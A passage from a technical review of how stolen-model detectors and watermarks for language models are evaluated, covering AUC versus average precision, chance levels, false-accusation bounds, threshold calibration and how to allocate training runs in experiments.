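AP = 1 − (share of independent models) × average of (FPR / share of all suspects flagged)

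where both averages run over the extracted models. In the example, the false positive rates at the three extracted models are 0, 0.2 and 0.6. Their average is 0.27, so the AUC is 0.73. For AP, each rate is first divided by the share of suspects flagged at that point, which is 1/8, 3/8 and 6/8. The average becomes 0.44, and 1 − (5/8) × 0.44 = 0.72. Dividing by the share flagged gives more weight to false positives near the top of the ranking, where that share is small.

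Correcting one mistake by swapping the models at ranks 2 and 3 raises the AUC from 0.73 to 0.80, and so does swapping those at ranks 5 and 6 instead. AP rises to 0.83 with the first swap but only to 0.76 with the second. McDermott and colleagues prove that, in general, correcting any such mistake raises the AUC by the same amount, while AP rises more when the mistake is nearer the top of the ranking. They recommend the AUC when nobody knows how people will use the classifier, or when missing a positive is worse than a false positive. They recommend the precision-recall area when false positives are much worse and fairness between groups is not a concern.

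Their reservation about groups comes from finding that when positives are much more common in one group than in another, choosing classifiers by precision-recall area tends to favour improvements within the first group. Something similar could happen in a detector test that pools two families of models when most of the copies belong to one family. The detector with the highest AP might be the one that works best on that family.

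They also checked the citations in 424 papers claiming that precision-recall area is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 cited nothing for the claim, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make it. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who recommended looking at the curve but never said that the area under it should replace the AUC.

McDermott and colleagues answer the complaint that an AUC can look misleadingly high by arguing that models should be compared using a measure that rewards the right improvements, whatever the size of the number. This answers only part of Saito and Rehmsmeier's case, because the AUC and the precision-recall area also picked different winners in the genome data. The program with the highest precision-recall area had an AUC of just 0.772, but it was better near the top of the ranking, where a biologist would start looking. Richardson and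 colleagues deal with this by computing the ROC area only up to a low false positive rate, which measures performance near the top without depending on the mix of positives and negatives.

Recent papers still differ on which measure to prefer. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting when a trained agent meets unfamiliar conditions, uses the AUC as its main measure and the precision-recall area as its second. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classifying rare cases such as card fraud, prefers the precision-recall area to the AUC, citing Saito and Rehmsmeier.

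Class imbalance is a weak reason to prefer AP for stolen-model detectors. Zhao and colleagues had only one and a half to two negatives for each positive, a ratio they chose themselves. AP from such a test is a poor guide to the precision an owner would get among real suspects, so AUC is better for comparing results across papers. McDermott and colleagues' other reason for using AP is stronger here, because an owner who accuses an honest competitor may do serious harm, and accusations will begin at the top of the ranking. It is therefore reasonable to use AP to compare two detectors tested on the same models. With only thirty or fifty suspects, a paper can also print every score so that readers can compute both measures and compare them.

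## The ranking experiments on watermarked language models

Two studies compared detectors for language models by ranking copies and independent models and computing average precision. Zhao and colleagues tested DRW (distillation-resistant watermarking), their wave watermark for text classifiers, in 2022 and GINSEW, the version for models that write text, in 2023.

Both studies used models that are small by today's standards. DRW used versions of BERT with 110 million parameters (adjustable weights), and one copy took about an hour to train. GINSEW mostly used a basic Transformer with six layers to process the input and six to generate the output. *Watermark Basins* (Chang, Elsahar and colleagues, 2026) tested 1,200 copies with up to 8.2 billion parameters. The two older studies are worth studying mainly because they show how much the ranking's design affects the result.

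### DRW's thirty models per task

Zhao and colleagues used four tasks: sorting film reviews, judging whether two sentences mean the same, tagging each word in news text with one of 47 parts of speech, and finding names in the same text. For each task they trained three groups of ten models:

- copies of the watermarked model;
- copies of the same model without the watermark;
- models trained on the true labels.

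Within a group, the models differed in their random starting weights. The experimenters ran the test once with copies trained on soft labels and once with copies trained on hard labels.

The rival detector was a reduced form of DeepJudge. Zhao and colleagues kept only one of its distances, the JSD, and measured it on ordinary text instead of specially altered inputs. The table therefore shows how well that distance works, and the full detector might have performed differently.

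| Score | Labels copied | Film reviews | Sentence pairs | Parts of speech | Names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRW's P_snr | Soft | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DRW's P_snr | Hard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DeepJudge's JSD | Soft | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| DeepJudge's JSD | Hard | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.48 | 0.40 |

With ten positives and twenty negatives, random scores give a mean AP of 0.40, with a standard deviation of 0.10. On names with hard labels, the JSD performed exactly at chance. Its results on parts of speech were 0.8 and 1.4 standard deviations above chance, which could easily be luck. Of its four imperfect results, only the 0.84 is clearly better than random. Zhao and colleagues don't mention the chance level.

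The score ranges for the two difficult tasks show what went wrong.

| Task and labels | JSD, copies | JSD, negatives | P_snr, copies | P_snr, negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, soft | 0.087–0.279 | 0.016–0.444 | 20.59–28.73 | 0.012–2.309 |
| Parts of speech, hard | 0.029–0.112 | 0.010–0.432 | 16.23–25.67 | 0.182–2.869 |
| Names, soft | 0.002–0.201 | 0.001–0.416 | 17.25–25.22 | 0.105–4.243 |
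| Names, hard | 0.011–0.052 | 0.009–0.274 | 16.19–25.49 | 0.203–4.183 |

In every row, the copies' distances lie within the range of the negatives' distances, so no threshold could separate the two groups. The model ranked most suspicious by distance was always a negative. But the watermark scores of copies and negatives never came close to overlapping.

The AP of 0.84 reported on names with soft labels does not fit these ranges. A negative had the smallest distance of all, 0.001, so the AP could be at most 0.80, with all ten copies ranked directly after that negative. The software may have interpolated, which raises AP, or the figure may be an average over several rankings. Either way, the comparison with chance is only approximate.

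### The unwatermarked copies

It is not entirely clear which models counted as negatives. Zhao and colleagues describe the three groups in one sentence that ends with "as negative samples", and that phrase could apply to the last group alone or to the last two.

The unwatermarked copies cannot have counted as positives, because with twenty positives and ten negatives even the worst possible ranking has an AP of 0.47, and one of DeepJudge's results was 0.40. In a later experiment, Zhao and colleagues used ten positives and twenty negatives and called the set-up similar, so they probably counted the unwatermarked copies as negatives in the main test too. If they left those copies out, there were only ten negatives and the chance level was 0.57, which would put DeepJudge's 0.54, 0.48 and 0.40 all below chance.

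Counting the unwatermarked copies as negatives unfairly penalizes a similarity detector, which should flag them as stolen. Chen and colleagues' own tests of DeepJudge used only independently trained models as negatives.

Suppose a similarity detector separates every copy from the independent models but cannot detect the watermark. It ranks all twenty copies above the ten independent models, with the watermarked and unwatermarked copies in random order. Its AP will be 0.57 on average, the same as for random scores with ten negatives, because the independent models rank below every watermarked copy and so don't affect AP. The APs of 0.54 and 0.48 on parts of speech could therefore come from a distance that separated every copy from the independent models, or from one that separated hardly any. Separate score ranges for the unwatermarked copies and the independent models would have shown which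 was the case.

On the film reviews, DeepJudge's JSD may have reached a perfect AP partly because of the watermark it was competing against. According to the formula in the paper, the JSD measures the distance between the suspect's answers and the watermarked answers. If the protected model rates a review 99% positive, the watermark can move the answer to anywhere between 71% and 99%. Averaged over the wave and over all inputs, half of which carry no watermark, this puts a copy that is exact except for lacking the watermark about 0.02 away from the protected model. The negatives in the soft-label test were at similar distances, 0.012 to 0.032, while the watermarked copies were at 0.001 to 0.002.

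By the same reasoning, there should be a gap on parts of speech and names, where the watermark changes confident answers at least as much, but there was none. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low AP to the overlapping ranges but do not explain why they overlap.

### How strong the watermark must be

All these results are for a watermark strength of 0.2. Zhao and colleagues also repeated the name-finding test at ten strengths from 0.02 to 0.2, each with ten positives and twenty negatives. The ranking was no longer perfect below 0.12.

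At a watermark strength of 0.2, a probability of 60% becomes a value between 43% and 71%. The range narrows to between 48% and 68% at a strength of 0.12, and to between 58% and 62% at 0.02. A wave this small is hard for a copy to learn, or at least hard to detect in the periodogram among the copy's other errors.

A provider wants the weakest watermark that works, since a stronger one reduces accuracy. On film reviews, raising the strength from 0 to 0.7 lowered accuracy by around 10%. A strength of 0.2 leaves some margin above the lower limit of 0.12, but that limit comes from one task and one way of copying. It could be higher for a thief who mixes in other data.

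### Two watermarks made of synonyms

The experiments compared GINSEW with two watermarks based on word choice. The first comes from *Protecting Intellectual Property of Language Generation APIs with Lexical Watermark* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2021). The owner lists common adjectives and finds synonyms for each in WordNet, a database of word meanings. A secret function then picks one word from each set, and the protected model always uses that word. This sometimes produces bad English. In one example, a copy that had learned to replace "great" with "outstanding" produced the phrase "a outstanding deal of individual variability".

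He and colleagues did not rank models. They had a suspect process 200 texts and counted how often it used the owner's words. With two words in each set, they assumed that an innocent model picks the owner's word half of the time, so the p-value is that of a series of coin tosses:

p = 2 × min( P(X ≥ k), P(X ≤ k) )

Here k is the number of times the suspect used the owner's words, and X is the number of heads in as many coin tosses as the suspect's text has words from the sets. If 35 of 40 such words are the owner's choices, p is about 1.4 × 10⁻⁶.

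The p-value is unreliable when the tosses are not independent, as it assumes. A model that always writes "great" will do so forty times in forty, whether or not it learned this from the protected model. If the owner's key also happens to select "great", an innocent model can have a tiny p-value. Using many different sets of synonyms reduces this risk, because an innocent model's habits will match the key on some sets and not on others. Ranking copies against many innocent models avoids the assumption, because it compares the copies with what innocent models actually write.

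The second rival, *CATER* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2022), is harder for a thief to notice. A thief can expose the first watermark by counting words, because it makes some words unusually common. CATER bases its choice between synonyms on the grammar of the sentence. The model might write "area" after a pronoun and "region" after a word such as "the", so that each word stays about as common overall.

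In exchange, CATER gives a weaker signal than the earlier method. On one translation task, the p-value for a CATER copy was below 10⁻⁷, compared with 10⁻¹⁰ for the earlier method. He et al. warn that owners could use CATER to sue innocent services, and advise judges to require a p-value below 10⁻⁶. Many of their own copies might escape detection under that rule. When they copied larger pretrained models with three designs on two tasks, they reported three p-values as below 10⁻⁵, one as below 10⁻⁴ and two as below 10⁻³.

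### GINSEW's fifty models per task

Zhao and colleagues compared the three watermarks on ROCStories and on two collections of German texts with English translations, IWSLT14 and WMT14. In ROCStories, the model reads four sentences of a story and writes the fifth. For each task and watermark, they trained 20 copies of the watermarked model and 30 independent models on the original data. They ranked the models by P_snr for GINSEW and by hit ratio, the share of the owner's words, for the other two watermarks.

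The experiments also simulated a thief who replaces words with random synonyms to destroy the watermark. The thief takes 50 sets of synonyms from WordNet, filtered to remove poor matches, and chooses among them according to how common each word is. The table gives AP multiplied by 100, as in the paper. Random scores would give an average AP of 44 on this scale, with a standard deviation of 7.

| Watermark | Synonyms randomised | IWSLT14 | WMT14 | ROCStories |
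|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical | No | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CATER | No | 76.4 | 78.3 | 83.2 |
| GINSEW | No | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Lexical | Yes | 63.1 | 62.3 | 59.6 |
| CATER | Yes | 68.5 | 63.1 | 64.2 |
| GINSEW | Yes | 87.7 | 86.9 | 93.2 |

Without the attack, GINSEW and the lexical watermark were equally good at detection, but GINSEW did slightly less harm to the text. On IWSLT14, it lowered BLEU, a score for how closely translations match human ones, from 34.6 to 34.2, while the lexical watermark lowered it to 33.9.

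After the attack, GINSEW was 19 to 29 points ahead of the better rival on each task. The rivals were still 2.2 to 3.5 standard deviations above chance, so randomising synonyms weakened their signals but did not remove them.

This comparison favours GINSEW in three ways. First, the attack targets what the other two watermarks depend on, and Zhao and colleagues tried no attack designed against GINSEW's wave. Second, GINSEW's detector used the suspect's probabilities, while a hit ratio can be calculated from the suspect's text alone. Third, the hit ratio may be a poor score for CATER. Zhao and colleagues' formula counts the owner's words without mentioning the grammatical condition. If they ignored that condition, the score would miss most of the signal, because CATER is designed to leave overall word counts nearly unchanged.

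It is also unclear why the attack affected GINSEW. Zhao and colleagues describe the attack as post-processing of the thief's output. Changing words after the model has written them would not change the probabilities inside the model, which GINSEW checks for the wave. Perhaps they trained the copies on the randomised text, or ran the detector on the altered text in this test. This matters because a thief who can weaken the watermark by editing the copy's output does not need to retrain anything.

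This time the negatives included no unwatermarked copies, which made the ranking fairer to detectors that measure similarity but removed a control. All the positives had learned from machine-written text and all the negatives from the original data, so a score could separate them by responding to machine-written training text rather than to the watermark. This is unlikely for GINSEW, since ordinary machine-written text would not be expected to follow a wave at a secret frequency. It is more plausible for a hit ratio, because a model trained on machine translations may use different synonyms for reasons unrelated to the watermark.

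### Smaller copies

In the main test, the copies had the same design as the protected model. Zhao and colleagues also tried copies with other designs, without randomising synonyms.

| Copy | BLEU, IWSLT14 | AP × 100, IWSLT14 | AP × 100, ROCStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model (BART or mBART) | 34.0 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer, 6 + 6 layers | 34.2 | 100 | 100 |
| Transformer, 4 + 4 layers | 33.9 | 100 | 100 |
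| Transformer, 2 + 2 layers | 33.2 | 64.4 | 53.7 |
| ConvS2S (a different kind of network) | 33.7 | 84.2 | 92.1 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that GINSEW protects a model regardless of the copy's architecture, which is hard to reconcile with the last two rows. If this test also used 20 copies and 30 independent models, the score of 53.7 is only 1.4 standard deviations above chance. They suspect that the smaller models have too few parameters to learn the hidden signal, which seems plausible.

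The small copies were still useful. On IWSLT14, the two-layer Transformer scored one BLEU point lower than the six-layer one. Randomising synonyms lowered BLEU by about as much, to 33.1, but left GINSEW with an AP of 87.7. Training a smaller model, which is also cheaper, reduced the AP to 64.4. Zhao and colleagues had argued that a suspect model that copies the protected model well will carry the watermark. The two-layer copies suggest that a model can learn most of the task without learning much of the watermark.

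A thief can also dilute the watermark by training the copy on a mixture of watermarked and original data. The signal in such copies grew with the watermarked share, and Zhao and colleagues consider detection strong if that share is at least half. They measured P_snr in this experiment and did not report a ranking against independent models, so the results don't show how many false alarms an owner would have to accept to catch copies with a smaller share.

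### Does an AP of 1.00 mean no false positives?

Zhao and colleagues empirically set a threshold of P_snr > 5.0 and claim that an mAP of 1.00 means no false positives. At that threshold, the claim is true of the thirty independent models in each ranking, but it doesn't follow for other models.

Once the owner has fixed the threshold, the false positive rate depends only on the scores of independent models. If the ranking of two-layer copies used the same thirty independent models as the main test, a threshold of 5.0 would have flagged the same number of independent models in both. AP still fell from 100 to 53.7 because the copies' scores fell.

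If noise alone pushes about one independent model in 150 above 5.0, as it would with a narrow frequency window, a test of thirty such models will produce no false positives 82% of the time. A test of this size therefore usually cannot distinguish a false positive rate of one in 150 from a rate of zero.

The DRW experiments raise a similar concern, because their highest-scoring negative, on film reviews, had a P_snr of 4.775, just under the threshold that GINSEW later used. In a separate GINSEW experiment with the usual settings, one watermarked copy scored 18.3 on translation and another scored 11.4 on stories. A stricter threshold of 8 would have caught both and made false alarms from chance much rarer, though it would also miss more of the weak copies.

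### One key per ranking

The ranking test in these studies resembles an earlier one for image classifiers in *Cosine Model Watermarking Against Ensemble Distillation*, which used more protected models. That experiment had ten watermarked models, each with its own secret key, ten copies of each, and another ten models trained on the true labels. For each key, the positives were the ten copies of the model with that key, and the negatives were the other 100 models, ninety of which carried a watermark with a different key. The reported mAP was the average over the ten keys, and the graphs included a line for random rankings. With this mix of models, the chance level is only 0.13.

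Neither language study included copies with other keys in its rankings. Each showed one example in which the detector used a wrong key and found no clear peak. The omission matters because a provider can give every customer a different key, which Zhao and colleagues present as an advantage of DRW. Such a provider wants to know which customer's answers trained the suspect, so copies trained on other customers' answers are negatives, and the detector has to distinguish their waves from the one it is looking for.

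The image experiment also tested copies that had learned from the averaged answers of up to eight models, only one of which was watermarked. The wave had to be stronger to keep mAP high as more models were averaged. In both language studies, every copy learned from a single protected model.

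## Thresholds, false accusations and the number of models needed

A ranking compares many suspects with one another, but an owner with a single suspect needs a threshold for accusing its developer and an estimate of how often innocent models would score above it.

### From ranking to verdict

A sound test uses two groups of independent models:

1. The experimenters score the first group (the calibration group) and choose a threshold from its scores.
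2. They freeze the threshold, the probes and all other settings.
3. They score the second group to measure the false positive rate (FPR).
4. They score the extracted models to measure the true positive rate (TPR).

Without the second group, the choice of threshold can guarantee that the test shows no false accusations. A threshold just above the highest of thirty innocent scores flags none of those thirty models, even if the detector assigns scores at random. On new innocent models of the same kind, it will flag about one in 31 on average.

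An owner who wants more than an average can use the Neyman–Pearson rule, as *VoteAlign* (2026) does in detecting images that someone has altered to fool a classifier. The owner picks a target FPR, α, and a tolerated risk, δ, that the true rate is higher than the target. The rule sorts the n calibration scores from lowest to highest and uses the k-th as the threshold, where k is the smallest rank r for which

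Σ C(n, i) (1 − α)ⁱ αⁿ⁻ⁱ ≤ δ, summed over i from r to n

The sum is the chance that at least r of the n scores fall below the cut-off that a share α of all innocent models exceed. If that happens, the r-th lowest score is too low to serve as a threshold. With 100 calibration models, a target of 5% and a risk of 5%, the rule picks the second-highest score. Taking the 95th-lowest score instead would give an FPR above 5% about 62% of the time.

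For a target of 1%, the rule needs at least 299 calibration models. With fewer, even the highest score is not a safe threshold.

The guarantee covers only models like those in the calibration group. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tests a watermark for identifying text from a language model. A threshold that flagged about 1% of the unwatermarked model's own text flagged 4.7% of human text, 4.1% of text from another model family and 4.5% of text from a harmlessly fine-tuned version. The remedy was to find the 1% threshold for each source separately and use the highest, which modestly reduced detection. These are error rates over texts, but an owner could also set a threshold for each group of independent models, such as those trained on similar data and those fine-tuned from the same public model, and use the highest.

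### Performance at a low false positive rate

The AUC covers every possible threshold, including many that no careful owner would use. *TPR at 1% FPR* is the largest share of extracted models that a detector can catch while flagging at most 1% of the independent ones. Measuring this requires at least 100 independent models. With 30, one false positive gives an FPR of 3.3%, so "TPR at 1% FPR" is just the TPR with no false positives.

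*Partial AUC* averages over a range of strict thresholds instead of relying on one. It takes the area A under the ROC curve between an FPR of 0 and some limit α, then rescales it:

pAUC = ½ × [1 + (A − α²/2) / (α − α²/2)]

Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. If a detector catches 80% of copies at every FPR up to 5%, A is 0.04 and the partial AUC is 0.90.

Zhang, Safronov and Martin (2026) report both AUC and the detection rate at a low FPR in *Stemma* because a false claim can have serious legal and reputational consequences. Their detector, Stemma, checks whether a suspect language model repeats the protected model's wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. In one comparison, Nikolić and colleagues' agreement test had a higher AUC than Stemma (0.988 against 0.965) but found fewer of the related models at an FPR of 1% (81.6% against 89.8%).

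*Membership is Ownership* (2026) found a similar problem in a test that recognises a stolen image generator by its response to the owner's training images. The AUC was at least 0.879 for all seven protected models, but the TPR at FPRs of 0.1% and 0.01% varied substantially between models. These FPRs measure how often the test mistook other images for training images, so they don't show how often it would wrongly accuse a developer.

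It is reasonable to accept many missed copies to avoid one false accusation. A false accusation harms somebody who did nothing wrong, while a missed copy leaves the owner no worse off than having no detector.

### How much a few innocent models can prove

Suppose a detector flags none of n independent models. If its true FPR is p and the models are a random sample of the innocent models in question, the chance of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

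(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With any higher FPR, the test would have produced at least one false positive more than 95% of the time.

| Independent models, none flagged | 95% upper bound on the FPR |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

When a detector produces no false positives on n models, 3/n is a good approximation of the upper bound on its false positive rate if n is more than about twenty. The bound is the highest rate reasonably consistent with the result, and the true rate may be much lower. One false positive among thirty models raises the bound to 15%, and an owner who sees one needs a total of 473 models, with no further false positives, to bring the bound down to 1%.

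The thirty independent models in each GINSEW ranking are too few to rule out an FPR of 9%. Likewise, if a detector catches all ten extracted models in a test, the 95% lower bound on its TPR is 74%.

The random-sample assumption matters more than the arithmetic. Training 299 models with one recipe and different seeds gives a 1% bound on the false accusation rate only for models made with that recipe. The bound doesn't cover a competitor's model, which comes from a different recipe, with its own data and perhaps its own pretrained starting point.

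### When few suspects are stolen

Suppose an owner checks 10,000 models, of which 100 are stolen, with a detector that has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 5%. It flags 90 of the stolen models and 495 of the 9,900 innocent ones. Only 90 of the 585 accusations, or about 15%, are correct.

| FPR | Correct accusations if 1 suspect in 100 is stolen | If 1 in 2 is stolen |
|---|---|---|
| 9.5% | 9% | 90% |
| 5% | 15% | 95% |
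| 1% | 48% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 99.9% |

The first row uses the upper bound from thirty models. If stolen models are rare among the suspects, a detector that made no errors on thirty independent models could therefore be wrong in nine out of ten accusations. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) warns of the same effect for AI-generated images and video, where a detector with a high AUC can produce more false allegations than correct detections.

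Other evidence can change the odds for a particular suspect. If account records already make it as likely as not that a company collected the protected model's answers, the last column applies, and only one accusation in twenty is wrong even with an FPR of 5%. An owner who runs the detector on every new model in the market is in the first situation.

The risk of a false accusation also grows with the number of suspects tested. At an FPR of 1%, an owner who tests 100 innocent models has a 63% chance of flagging at least one, if the errors are independent. The risk grows in the same way when a provider gives each customer a separate watermark key and tries fifty keys on one suspect. Dividing the permitted error rate by the number of keys, and applying the result to each key, keeps the overall risk within the original limit.

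A detector can have different thresholds for different purposes. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* suggests that a sensitive detector can pick cases for internal review, while public accusations require stronger corroboration. Zhang and colleagues likewise advise against basing enforcement on Stemma's scores alone.

### Chance within a suspect and differences between suspects

Many detectors report a p-value instead of a raw score. The p-value often measures something different from a bound based on thirty models, so even a p-value of one in a million is not necessarily better than such a bound.

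For a watermark made of synonym pairs, the p-value calculation assumes that an innocent model picks the owner's word half of the time. In practice, this rate varies between innocent models. Suppose it averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points. The detector flags a suspect if its p-value is below 0.01.

| Words checked per suspect | FPR the detector assumes | Actual share of innocent models flagged |
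|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 14% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 35% |

More words make the problem worse. With 10,000 words, a model whose true rate is 53% is six standard errors from 50%, which gives a p-value around 10⁻⁹. The model indeed does not choose evenly between the words, but the p-value doesn't show that it learned this from the protected model, because about one innocent model in six has a rate at least that high.

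*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* gives an extreme example. Suppose models that never saw a certain text have a loss on it of either 0 or 1, with equal probability, depending on chance in training. Their loss on every other unseen text is 1. A test that treats a low loss as proof of training will wrongly flag half of the models that never saw the text. But someone who estimates the error rate by running the test on other unseen texts with one model will find no errors.

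A careful recent test still leaves this gap. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, train a language model to end its answers with certain sentence structures, such as "the result comes to 42". To check a suspect, the owner asks it 100 questions and counts the answers that end this way. Three unmarked models produced no such endings in 100 answers each. From 0 in 100, the formula above gives an upper bound of 2.95% per answer, which Sun and colleagues put into a standard inequality for sums of independent events:

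threshold = 100 × 0.0295 + √((100/2) × ln(1/0.001)) = 2.95 + 18.58 = 21.5, rounded up to 22

If no innocent model uses these endings in more than 2.95% of its answers, and the answers are roughly independent, the chance of an innocent model reaching 22 is below one in a thousand. Sun and colleagues sensibly did not pool the three results into 0 out of 300, because pooling would mean assuming that all three models have the same rate.

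But the same concern applies to untested innocent models. A model that happens to end 30% of its answers this way would reach the threshold 97% of the time. Testing three models reveals little about how common such models are, since the upper bound on their share is 63%. The 0.001 figure is the probability that a suspect reaches the threshold by chance if its habits resemble those of the three tested models.

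Dataset inference had the same weakness when it gave an innocent model a p-value of 10⁻⁸. Retraining can partly check for this. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) trained an independent copy of the protected model from scratch, with a new seed and the same settings, and calculated p-values for samples of its text. Small p-values were no more common than expected by chance. The copy was a hard negative, but even many samples from one model can't show how a differently made model would behave.

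### Antidistillation Fingerprinting

A p-value can bound the FPR over models if its randomness comes from a secret key that the owner drew independently of the suspect. Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use such a key to detect language models trained on another model's answers. (Despite the name, their method is a watermark, because it changes the answers.)

For each pair of preceding tokens, the key marks a random half of the vocabulary as "green". An older watermark raises the scores of all green tokens equally when the protected model chooses its next token. Xu and colleagues instead consult a small stand-in for the copier's model, called a proxy, and change the score of token t in proportion to

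qₜ × (Gₜ − L)

Here qₜ is the proxy's probability for the token, Gₜ is 1 if the token is green and 0 otherwise, and L is the proxy's total probability for green tokens. If L is 0.5, a green token with a probability of 40% gets a boost of 0.20, and one with a probability of 1% gets 0.005. The method therefore concentrates on likely tokens, where training on the answers should shift the copier's model most.

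To check a suspect, the owner gives it n pieces of text and finds g, the average probability that its next token is green. If the suspect returns only text, the owner uses the share of sampled tokens that are green. The p-value is at most

p = exp(−2n(g − 0.5)²)

With 10,000 pieces of text, a green share of 51% gives a p-value of 0.14, and 52% gives 0.0003.

The formula holds no matter how unusual an innocent model's word choices are. If a model always writes "great" after a certain pair of tokens, there is still a 50% chance that the key made "great" green there. The owner counts each pair of preceding tokens only once, so every observation depends on a fresh random list. The older synonym watermarks don't have this safeguard and count repeated uses of the same word as independent observations.

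To check this, Xu and colleagues trained 100 models on a protected model's watermarked answers to school mathematics problems and another 100 on its answers without the watermark. In the most realistic setting, the suspect returned only text, its design differed from the proxy's, and the owner did not have the exact answers it had trained on. Their method caught 55% of the copies with no false positives, while the older watermark caught 24%. In every setting, the share of innocent models with p-values below a given threshold was no higher than that threshold.

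By itself, finding no false positives among 100 models gives an upper bound of 3% on the false positive rate. Because the key is random, an owner who accuses only when the p-value is below 0.001 has at most a 0.1% chance of accusing any particular innocent model, even if nobody has tested one. The 55% does not apply to this rule, because it was calculated for a threshold based on the innocent models' lowest p-value.

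The watermark considerably reduced the protected model's accuracy. The model solved 67% of the problems at the strength used in this test and around 80% at a weaker setting. A provider may accept that loss for suspicious customers but is unlikely to accept it for everyone, so a copier may get a mixture of watermarked and clean answers. Xu and colleagues found that the signal weakens as the watermarked share falls.

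The guarantee is about the random choice of key, so one unlucky key could falsely flag many similar innocent models at once. Trying many keys on the same models can test for this without more training. *Intellectual Property Protection of Hyperdimensional Computing Classifiers* (2026) ran 36,000 checks per data set on clean models and on models watermarked with other keys. For two ten-category image collections, a model was flagged if it matched at least 11 of 50 secret answers. The formula predicted a false-flag rate of 0.935%, and the observed rates were 0.925% and 0.966%. This is good evidence that the key works as intended, though the checks used far fewer than 36,000 separate models.

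The guarantee also requires that the suspect's behaviour be independent of the key. A developer who never queried the protected model may still have trained on web pages that its customers wrote with it. If those pages contain enough watermarked text, the developer's model will carry the watermark and the p-value will be low, but an accusation of extraction would be false.

### Models that share a parent

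The bounds above also assume that the results are independent, but copies of one protected model share its quirks. If a watermark is weak in that model, it will probably be weak in all thirty copies.

Suppose a test has ten protected models and thirty copies of each. The detector catches every copy of eight of them, but only 40% of the copies of the other two. Overall it catches 264 of 300, or 88%. Treating the 300 results as independent gives a 95% interval of about 84% to 92%. But the result depends mostly on how many of the ten models have copies that are hard to detect, and an interval that accounts for this runs from roughly 70% to 100%. The 300 copies estimate the average only about as precisely as seventeen independent copies would.

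To calculate such an interval, experimenters can resample the results in two stages, a form of the bootstrap:

1. Draw ten protected models at random from the ten tested, allowing repeats.
2. For each one drawn, draw thirty of its copies in the same way.
3. Calculate the average TPR.
4. Repeat a few thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

If the test compares the same independent models with every protected model, each resampling round should draw one set of independent models and use it for all the protected models. Drawing a new set for each protected model would hide the effect of an independent model that resembles several protected models. If the threshold comes from the same data, each round should also recalculate it. With only two or three protected models, resampling of any kind provides little information about others, so it is better to report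 the results for each one.

Repeated runs show how much results vary between protected models only if the protected model changes from run to run. *LiteGuard* reports an AUC for photographs with a standard deviation of only 0.7 points over five runs, but each task had one designated protected model, so the small deviation shows that the method gives stable results for that model. Shams and colleagues used a new protected model in each of their twenty repetitions, so their spread is a better guide to what another owner could expect.

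Dependence is easiest to overlook when a test's size is given in pairs. The 672 negative pairs in Stemma's main benchmark come from only 56 models in seven families, with two protected models per family. Each combination of two families supplies 32 pairs, so one accidental resemblance between families could affect almost 5% of the negatives. Three of the seven families are versions of Qwen, which makes such a resemblance more likely. The benchmark therefore measures an FPR of 1% less reliably than 672 independent pairs would.

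*Identities, Not Pairs* (Khazem, 2026) measured the effect in systems that judge whether two images show the same object, such as a particular product or landmark. Some objects resemble many others, so they cause false matches in many pairs. A 95% confidence bound that treated the pairs as independent failed in up to 55% of calibration draws. For a model detector, the remedy is likewise to treat models or families as the sample, even if each appears in dozens of comparisons.

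### Spending a training budget

For one extraction recipe, the uncertainty in an average score depends on how much protected models differ from each other and how much copies of the same model differ:

variance of the average = σ_P² / P + σ_S² / (P × S)

If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points between protected models and 5 points between seeds, testing twenty copies of one protected model, each with a different seed, gives a standard error of 10.1 points. Testing two copies each of ten protected models gives 3.4 points. Adding seeds cannot reduce the error that comes from variation between protected models.

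This is a reason to test many protected models when a paper claims that a detector works in general. But an owner preparing a case about one model learns little from tests on other protected models, so nearly the whole budget should go to recipes and independent models.

A paper with a budget of 200 training runs could divide it like this:

| Models | Number |
|---|---|
| Protected models | 8 |
| Extracted models: 5 recipes with 2 seeds for each protected model | 80 |
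| Independent models for setting the threshold | 59 |
| Independent models for the final test | 53 |

The Neyman–Pearson rule needs at least 59 calibration models to give an FPR of at most 5% with 95% confidence. If the detector then flags none of the other 53 models, the final test alone gives an upper bound of 5.5% on the FPR. Scoring the 59 models against all eight protected models produces 472 scores, but these come from only 59 independent models.

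Both groups should have the same mixture of easy and hard negatives, and most runs should go to the hard ones. Two seeds per recipe are enough to show whether seeds matter much. The five recipes should differ in ways likely to affect detection, such as the source of the queries, the kind of answers copied and the size of the copy. The paper should report results for each recipe separately, because an average over five hand-picked recipes doesn't estimate how often the detector would catch an unknown thief. If the detector learns from example models, additional models are needed for that training.

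A small pilot can improve how the runs are divided. With two protected models, two recipes and three seeds, it needs only fourteen runs, including those for the protected models. If the results barely differ between seeds, the main experiment can use one seed per recipe. This saves forty runs, which is enough to add six protected models and their copies. Using them instead to add forty independent models to the final test would lower the upper bound on the false accusation rate from 5.5% to 3.2%.

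Lowering that bound to 1% would take 299 models in the final test alone. That is infeasible for large language models, so a watermark with a random key is the more practical way to justify a low false positive rate.

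## Checking the test with a simple baseline and a dishonest accuser

A detector may do well in a test only because the test models are easy to tell apart. An easy way to check is to run a much simpler detector on the same models. If the simpler detector does just as well, the test gives no reason to prefer the complicated one. Godinot and colleagues did this for fingerprints of image classifiers, and their baseline came close to the best published methods on almost every kind of theft.

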